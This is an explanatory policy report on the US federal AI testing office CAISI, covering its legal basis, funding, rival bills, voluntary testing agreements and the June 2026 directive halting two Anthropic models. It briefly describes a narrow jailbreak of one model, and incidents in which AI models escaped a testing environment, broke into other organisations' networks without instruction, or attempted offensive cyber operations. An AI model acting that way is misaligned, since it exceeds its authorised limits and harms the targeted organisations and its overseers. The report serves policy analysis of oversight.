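# Designing a US institute for frontier AI safety: legal basis, conflicts of interest and appeals

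## What does the United States have now, and what is being proposed?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that tests advanced AI models. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce that mostly issues voluntary guidance. No statute created CAISI. Developers hand over their models by agreement, and the office has no power to make them delay, change or withdraw one. During 2026, members of Congress, companies and researchers put forward rival plans for the office. Some would write it into law with few changes, while others would replace it or set above it a regulator with power to hold a model back. As of December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these plans.

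### Three names in three years

The office began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's executive order on AI that October. The Commerce Department placed it in NIST. According to the EA Crux Project's online wiki (*US AI Safety Institute*, 2025), it had a first budget of $10 million, no direct regulatory authority, and a consortium of more than 280 members that included the major AI companies. It made its first formal agreements with developers in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart in the two governments' first joint evaluation.

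President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the office survived. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name but keeping the office within NIST. It became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, according to NIST slides (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce also gave it work one would not expect of a testing laboratory, such as guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

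By October 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change seems to be one of vocabulary. The federal government now uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", a choice that some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page closely match those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI remains the more convenient name because the 2026 bills and most of the commentary on them use it.

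### What the office does

Government bodies that deal with a risky technology can do three jobs. A standards body describes good methods that others may follow or ignore. An evaluator tests products and reports what it finds. A regulator issues binding rules or orders and can punish those who break them. Some agencies do all three. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) uses as a comparison, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards.

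CAISI does the first two jobs. In October 2026, acting as a standards body, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten practices for handling incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. The practices include technical controls, monitoring, shutting the agent down and reporting, and the ninth is to notify the government. All ten are voluntary, so the document does not require a company to report an incident. In November, CAISI published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public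 comment until February 22, 2027.

Most of the bills focus on CAISI's role as an evaluator. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Much of this work is pre-release testing, in which people outside the company examine a model before the public can use it. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements for such tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

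NIST (2026) describes how the tests work. Developers often supply a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, which are the measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests. This lets testers find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

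There is dispute over how much of this work the public gets to see. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In August Khanna (2026), a California Democrat in the House, complained to the Commerce Department that results no longer appeared. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

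That is too broad. NIST's list of the office's output includes the October and November guidance, as well as entries on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, the second of which came out only in mid-August. Khanna's own letter also quotes a joint British and American evaluation from July of Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Recent results on American models seem to be missing. The Z.ai models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the government needs nobody's consent to test them or publish what it finds. The government receives American models under voluntary agreements, and there is almost no public record on them for 2026.

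### What it lacks

CAISI has no permanent director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and still held both jobs in November.

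It is also not quite clear whom the staff report to. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site The Information, Lutnick invited two White House officials in the spring to co-manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that an office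 closer to the president might gain prominence and perhaps money.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute has, according to ABC News. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it by the administration's AI Action Plan. Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that the right experts are hard to recruit, FedScoop (2026) reported.

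Congress funds a program in two steps. An authorization is a law that sets up or continues a program and states how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation is a later law that provides the money, usually a year at a time. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI. The House bill to codify the office (to write it into a statute, so that the executive branch alone cannot abolish it) would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) explains. If that bill became law, CAISI's funding would not change until Congress also passed an appropriation.

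The office also has little influence over the decisions that its tests might inform. In 2026 the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model at issue only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the evaluations seem to have counted for little. Transformer is a news publication that relies partly on unnamed sources here, so the details deserve some caution. Still, the episode suggests that better testing may not by itself lead to better decisions.

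The administration has added two other arrangements around CAISI, neither of which gives it a basis in statute. An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave instructions to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA, and in September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.

### The plans

The main bills would cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Under several bills, a model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. This threshold is convenient for lawyers because a developer can calculate the figure in advance from its chips and training schedule, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the House bills, also sets tiers of duties according to the developer's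 size. One of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, says that coverage depends on substantial spending on AI research and development.

The main bills define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk of a model helping someone release a pathogen could qualify. The single-incident requirement excludes job losses and harm to chatbot users that adds up one person at a time, however large the total.

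Three of the plans in Congress come largely from one member, the California Republican Jay Obernolte. The codification bill deals with the existing office and would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Great American AI Act is a much wider draft, which Obernolte leads with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would combine codification with frontier-model safety provisions, monitoring of AI's effects on workers, and preemption (the displacement of state laws by a federal one) of many state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, so the developers it covers would have to give the government notice that is voluntary today (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

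Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed another plan, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put testing in the Department of Energy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also outlined legislation for frontier developers in a November 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2".

| Plan | Sponsor | Date | Type of body | Strongest power | Status |
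|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill to codify CAISI | Rep. Obernolte (R-CA), with bipartisan backing | Committee vote June 25, 2026 | The existing office in NIST, with a new name | A statutory footing for the office's work | Unanimous approval in the House Science Committee |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan (D-MA) | In draft by June 2026 | A codified CAISI within a wider federal framework | Preemption of many state AI laws | Draft |
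| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte, Trahan and four others | July 23, 2026 | Outside evaluators under government license | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | Introduced in the House |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley (R-MO) and Blumenthal (D-CT) | September 2025 | Testing program in the Department of Energy | No deployment for developers who stay out of the program | Introduced in the Senate |
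| Amodei's outline | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | November 2026 | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies | Government power to block risky training | Published proposal |

There are several other proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in early October, on the same day that a House Democrat floated a draft on suing developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has two bills. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have a joint draft with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a shutdown bill, and Anthropic has draft legislation in addition to Amodei's outline.

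Another bill is meant to force Congress to create some form of federal review, though it sets up no institute itself. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a law that, among other conditions, requires the government to review and approve AI products before release. As of August 3, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the bill as introduced. The tracker, a long but selective list of AI bills, showed only one enacted law, on sexual images published without consent.

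The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

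## Does the institute need a law, or can voluntary agreements do the job?

Voluntary agreements have done a fair job of getting models tested. By mid-2026 the leading American developers were giving the government unreleased models that no federal law obliged them to share. But the agreements do not let the government hold a model back. When it wanted to do that in June 2026, it turned to export-control law, which Congress wrote with other technologies in mind. People disagree about whether to replace this power with one designed for frontier models, and about whether testing needs a law too.

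### What companies have agreed to

Under CAISI's first testing agreements, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST receives each company's major new models before and after release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Further agreements in May 2026 brought the number of companies to five. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, put the total number of pre-deployment evaluations at more than 40. The site gives the wrong date for the June executive order, so its figure may not be exact.

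If the number is roughly right, it is a lot of testing for such a small office. The agreements are weaker on coverage and openness. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. The May additions widened coverage, though Meta is not among the five companies. If one of the five stopped sending models, CAISI could do nothing about it.

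President Trump added a separate review with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it. He reportedly rejected the draft after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns.

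The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a review for one kind of danger, cyberattack. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in cyber operations, and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how well a model must do on the benchmark to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

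The 30-day period comes before the developer's planned release to the trusted partners, which comes before the public release, so the government gets a look quite early. The order makes 30 days the maximum and sets no minimum. It does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult several offices, including the Commerce Department, through NIST's director.

Under section 3(c) of the order, the review may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right that a court could enforce against the government, so a developer that believed officials had mishandled its model would have no claim under the order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the arrangement voluntary in form but credits it with "significant institutional architecture". The Congressional Research Service was more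 reserved. It noted that the review could miss risks if big developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the time was too short, and that the order provided no new money.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the review works in practice. On August 4, administration officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The government kept it private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Fortune, 2026). The evaluation standards are classified, and the White House announced no agreements after the meeting (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH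 AI Framework*, 2026).

There is a decent reason to keep the tests secret, since a published cyber benchmark could help attackers as well as developers who want to train their models to the test. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, because a company learns nothing dangerous from knowing who decides, how long they have, and what happens after a bad result.

The most recent arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with executives of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments, which the accord calls layers:

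- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
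- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

No government body takes part in any of the four. The auditor works for the company and reports to its board. Signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

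Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a breach. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for deception if it falsely told customers it had complied, but that would do nothing about an unsafe model. People also left the signing with different ideas of what they had agreed to. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

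The commitments had no dates for two months, until the administration's AI task force met the six companies on December 3 (with SpaceX now standing in for xAI, which it owns) and agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

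A company could meet the December deadline by hiring almost anyone as its auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, complained that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her complaint is correct, although Schellman sells this kind of audit and would gain from strict qualifications.

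| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Federal agencies; the NSA's director decides which models qualify | The company's own staff and an auditor it hires |
| What they look for | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities | Cyber capabilities | Whether the company's controls work |
| When | Before and after release | For up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | During training and deployment |
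| Which companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Any developer that chooses to take part | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia |
| Penalty for leaving | None | None | None |

Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no testing agreement with CAISI.

### How the government halted two Anthropic models

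On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the government directing it to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The directive covered those abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, is the main first-hand account of the letter's contents.

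Export controls limit which foreigners may receive American goods, software and technical knowledge. The rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is presumably how the directive could cover people in Anthropic's offices. The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

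The fullest public timeline is in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), an August 4 letter from five Democratic senators to six senior officials. The senators attribute the directive to the Commerce Department and to "an infrequently used authority", which they do not name. Anthropic referred only to "national security authorities". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

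According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specifics about the reasons. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. It said that it received the evidence only verbally, and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

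Much of Anthropic's objection depends on the distinction between a universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of forbidden capabilities, and a narrow one, which gets some forbidden help in particular circumstances. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, after thousands of hours of attempts by the American government, the British institute, private organizations and its own staff. It conceded that narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release anything new.

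This account comes from Anthropic, which has a great deal of money at stake, and the government may have known more than it told the company. The senators allowed for that, writing that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns". They said the concern was undisclosed at first and "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", which fits Anthropic's account but does not independently confirm it.

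Anthropic complied, said publicly that it disagreed, and negotiated. Neither its statement nor the senators' letter mentions a hearing or a formal appeal. Executive Order 14409 did not help Anthropic, because it creates no enforceable rights and expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws. If the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for controls on commercial technology, a lawsuit would also have been difficult, because Congress exempted decisions under that act from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies.

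On June 26 the department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The senators wrote that the two sides had reached this result "outside of public view", and they gave no terms in their letter.

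Also on June 26, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. The senators' letter mentions no directive in that case. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. The senators describe this incident at some length but mention no government restriction in response.

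So a disputed finding about one company's model led to a worldwide shutdown, while a real intrusion by another company's models led to no order that the senators knew of. Favoritism could explain the difference, but so could the limits of export controls, the tool the government had and used in June. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. They are poorly suited to a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own test system, where foreign access is not the problem, so they would not have been much use in July.

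The senators asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days. They asked which legal authorities the administration meant to use, which officials decide, how it tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and what notice, evidence and appeal a company can expect. One question was about changes to a model that officials request "formally or informally" while raising the possibility of an export control. The senators did not say that this had happened to OpenAI, but the question is worth asking about the voluntary limit on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI agreed to two weeks after the Anthropic directive.

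Most of this account comes from named sources. Anthropic and the senators agree on the date and scope of the directive, and the senators are on record about the partial restoration and GPT-5.6. Anthropic is the only source for the technical evidence. Accounts of what happened inside the government, including the reports described earlier of late testing by CAISI and rivalry among Trump's advisers, come from anonymous sources. These reports may well be true, but the argument for a law does not depend on them. The named sources are enough to show that an agency stopped a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, with no published standard and no visible procedure.

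### What a law could add

Of the six things usually said to require a statute, some do need an act of Congress, but the executive branch could make substantial progress on the others alone.

Compulsory access to models needs a law, because under an agreement the developer decides whether to submit its models and can stop submitting them. Congress could make access a condition of release, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. Congress could also require access to models that a company uses only internally. Reviews tied to a release can miss those models, and the July intrusion happened during an internal evaluation.

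Penalties also need a law. The draft Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow them and report serious safety incidents, and would penalize those that did not. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and take enforcement action. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan set this out in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two days after Trump signed his order. Much of this resembles what the six companies later promised in the accord, which has no penalties for breaking those promises.

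Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for a law than supporters suggest, because the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, already exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified material. Congress could add certainty by exempting a named category of records, so that companies need not rely on how an agency or a judge reads the general exemption. That certainty has some value, since the Congressional Research Service expects companies in the June review to face probing questions about architecture and training data. The service also warns that a federal store of such details could attract hackers, a danger that no disclosure rule removes. A broad exemption could go too far by hiding the changes to models that officials request. The senators asked how officials were recording those changes, as the disclosure and records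 laws require.

In arguing for a law, Obernolte and Trahan put most stress on the need for a framework "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". Recent history supports them, since any later president could revoke Executive Order 14409, as Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Still, CAISI survived that revocation without a statute. Its priorities changed, but a statute would have protected the old ones only if Congress had written them into it. A statute makes an office hard to abolish, but that benefit is limited because it doesn't fill a vacant director's post or provide each year's funding.

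Hiring is similar because federal pay law limits what an agency can offer people whom AI companies also want, and only Congress can raise those limits or exempt an office from them. The president can expand recruitment, as Executive Order 14409 did by directing the government to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through its existing Tech Force program, but this does not close the gap in pay.

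The June case bears most directly on the last item, a defined way to contest decisions. An agency can create its own appeals procedure, and the Commerce Department could have offered Anthropic one. But an agency can also change or ignore a procedure it adopted voluntarily, and it cannot give the courts a power of review that Congress has withheld. The senators sensibly say that such a process should include notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, protection for confidential information, deadlines, standards for emergencies, and reconsideration or appeal. Anthropic wanted much the same. In its statement protesting the directive, it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

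A law can also take existing powers away from officials. As long as they can use export controls to halt a model, officials in a hurry can bypass even a careful new procedure. Anthropic's draft bill would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and would bar every other department, agency or officer from doing so, The News International reported. The FRONTIER Act also prohibits using any other authority for such orders. An executive order could tell agencies not to use export controls this way, but the same president, or the next one, could quickly withdraw the instruction.

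### The case for staying voluntary

People who want to wait before legislating have better arguments than a general dislike of regulation or the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. The vice president restated that preference on the day of the accord, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

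The most obvious advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. CAISI had agreements with two leading developers within a year of its founding and with five by May 2026. Trump's order allowed 60 days for a new review, and officials were presenting one to the companies only days after the deadline. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing. Congress has enacted nothing on frontier AI over the same period, so anyone who wants models tested this winter has to rely on agreements.

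Voluntary agreements also encourage candor. Developers trust CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, which are among the most sensitive things they could share. They can do this because CAISI cannot fine them for what it finds. If the same office could also punish companies, their lawyers would want to review every file before sharing it. The office would then have a right to whatever the law listed but might see less of everything else. Companies have also been fairly open about their failures. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in their own testing, as Mascellino recounts. It is not quite clear how much of this openness is voluntary, since California and other states have begun to pass transparency laws.

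Testing methods also change quickly, and CAISI's guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft. Under the June order, the NSA's director can change the threshold for a covered model as models improve, but a threshold set in a statute stays the same until Congress amends it. The threshold of 10^26 operations in several of the bills could come to cover far too many models, or miss dangerous ones trained with less computing power.

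The final argument is that Congress might pass a bad law and then leave it unchanged for decades. Expensive audits are a nuisance to Google but could put a small competitor out of business. Even Desai, who sells audits, warns against a process that smaller firms cannot afford. The largest developers are also helping to write the rules. Anthropic, for example, has proposed a bill that would regulate Anthropic itself. On this view, companies should try the controls first, as they do under the accord, and Congress should then codify the ones that work.

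Defenders of these arguments can fairly say that the events of June did not test the voluntary review, because it did not exist yet. The agencies had until August 1 to design it. But it is not clear that a finished framework would have changed much. It covers models before their release, and Anthropic had already launched Fable 5. It also gives developers no enforceable rights and does not change export controls.

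The argument that voluntary agreements are faster holds for testing but not for emergencies. The government was able to stop two models within hours because Congress had passed an export-control law years earlier. A voluntary request might have worked just as quickly, as one may have with GPT-5.6. But the government can't count on a request working when the company disagrees, as Anthropic strongly did.

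The events of June also raise a problem for the argument from candor. Anthropic had done what a developer is supposed to do under the voluntary system by letting the government attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Yet by its own account, it got neither advance warning of the directive nor a proper explanation. A company in that position might reasonably wonder what it had gained by cooperating. The Congressional Research Service suggested in July that Congress might look at how such actions affect companies' compliance. Companies have shown little sign so far of pulling back, and Anthropic signed the accord three months later. But the accord does not commit anyone to share a model with the government, so signing it is poor evidence either way.

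In June there were no standards that outsiders could read, so Anthropic could not tell what Fable 5 had failed or what would count as passing. Its customers could not tell whether the model would return, or whether a competitor's would be next. The senators argued that this kind of uncertainty pushes buyers towards Chinese models, and they noted that the share price of one Chinese developer on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the directive. That proves little, because share prices move for many reasons, but the general point is sound. A hospital or a bank will hesitate to build on a product that may be withdrawn without warning. Congress can fix this and keep the standards flexible by putting the procedure in the statute and leaving the tests and thresholds to the institute, which can revise them as models change.

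The strongest argument against a law is that it could be badly written. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks by talking to officials, and a court might have taken longer. If Congress had made "any known jailbreak" grounds for suspension in a statute, negotiation would not have helped, and on Anthropic's account of the technology, no frontier model could have stayed on sale. Someone who fears an overcautious regulator could conclude from the events of June that an informal process allowed a mistake to be corrected quickly.

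That conclusion depends on officials being willing to back down and the company being big enough to reach them. Anthropic is one of the most valuable private companies in the world. A startup with one model and a few months of cash might not have survived the eighteen days, and under current arrangements it would have had no more right to an explanation than Anthropic did.

On the evidence so far, testing could remain voluntary for a while without disaster, provided that the big developers keep taking part and someone pays for it. The power to stop a model already rests on law rather than voluntary agreement, but it is a law about exports, and the question is whether Congress will replace it with one better suited to the purpose. The House bill to codify CAISI would make the office permanent but do little about this problem, since the Commerce Department could still send another letter like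 the one of June 12.

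## Where in government should it sit, and who should pay for it?

Most of the plans would leave the institute in the Department of Commerce, which halted Anthropic's models in June. Where it sits within the department matters a good deal, because a testing laboratory and a regulator need different things from the companies they deal with. The choice between Commerce and an independent commission matters less than it did a year ago, since the Supreme Court has ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of most such commissions at will. Funding may matter more than either of these choices. The bill that has advanced furthest in the House would pay for roughly 44 people.

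| Placement | Expertise | Independence | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center inside NIST (House CAISI bill) | Strong on measurement, weaker on weapons | Scientific habits, no formal protection | None |
| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (FRONTIER Act) | A new office that would have to hire | The Secretary of Commerce makes the appointment | Writes rules and licenses outside evaluators |
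| Board of officials and outside experts (Warner) | Broad, including people from AI companies | Fixed terms and several appointing officials | Designs tests, while other agencies enforce |
| Program in the Department of Energy (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Strong on nuclear and classified work | An ordinary department under the president | Can keep a model off the market |
| Independent commission (none of the main bills) | Depends on whom it can recruit | Much weaker since June 2026 | Whatever Congress grants |

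### A center inside NIST

Representative Obernolte introduced the House bill to codify CAISI, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, on June 18, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). His co-sponsors included Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later, according to its record of the meeting.

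The committee worked from a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish the center in NIST and three months to appoint its director. The director would test models under voluntary agreements, compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. The committee added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that do AI research. The director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

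NIST suits this work because measurement is its staff's job. They know less about weapons than the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies do, so the bill would require the director to consult all of them. IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests jointly with such departments anyway.

A center director inside NIST is also a fairly junior official. To make up for this, the bill would entitle the director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That might have helped in June, when CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence, though officials could still have ignored the director.

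Both proposals would codify the office only temporarily. The section that creates the center would expire five years after enactment, and the equivalent section of the draft Great American AI Act would expire after three. Congress would then have to renew the section to keep the office open, so opponents could close it without passing a bill.

The bill would also do little about the missing results on American models. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and could publish information supplied by a company only if the company agreed. Nothing in the text would stop the White House from asking staff to report to it informally, which ABC News says has already happened.

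### Helping companies and policing them

CAISI is supposed to be useful to the companies it tests. In a March 2026 slide, NIST (2026) listed supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy as the office's first focus area, and included shaping conditions abroad in favor of American AI as another. In October, a partnership between the office and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, produced a benchmark called DualChem. It should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

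Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and Scale is helping to write a test for all frontier developers. This is fairly normal for a standards body, because a small office needs outside help and the people who know most about testing models tend to have ties to the people who build them.

It would be a much bigger problem for a regulator. Companies are reluctant to be candid with regulators, and the regulator's own judgment may also suffer. Officials who have spent two years promoting American AI abroad will find it awkward to announce that a leading American model is unsafe.

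The United States has previously had one agency both promote a technology and regulate its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission did this for nuclear power from the 1950s. Critics came to believe that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split the agency. Safety regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most of its other work went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

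The House bill deals with the conflict by keeping the two jobs apart. If a company gave information to the center, no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities.

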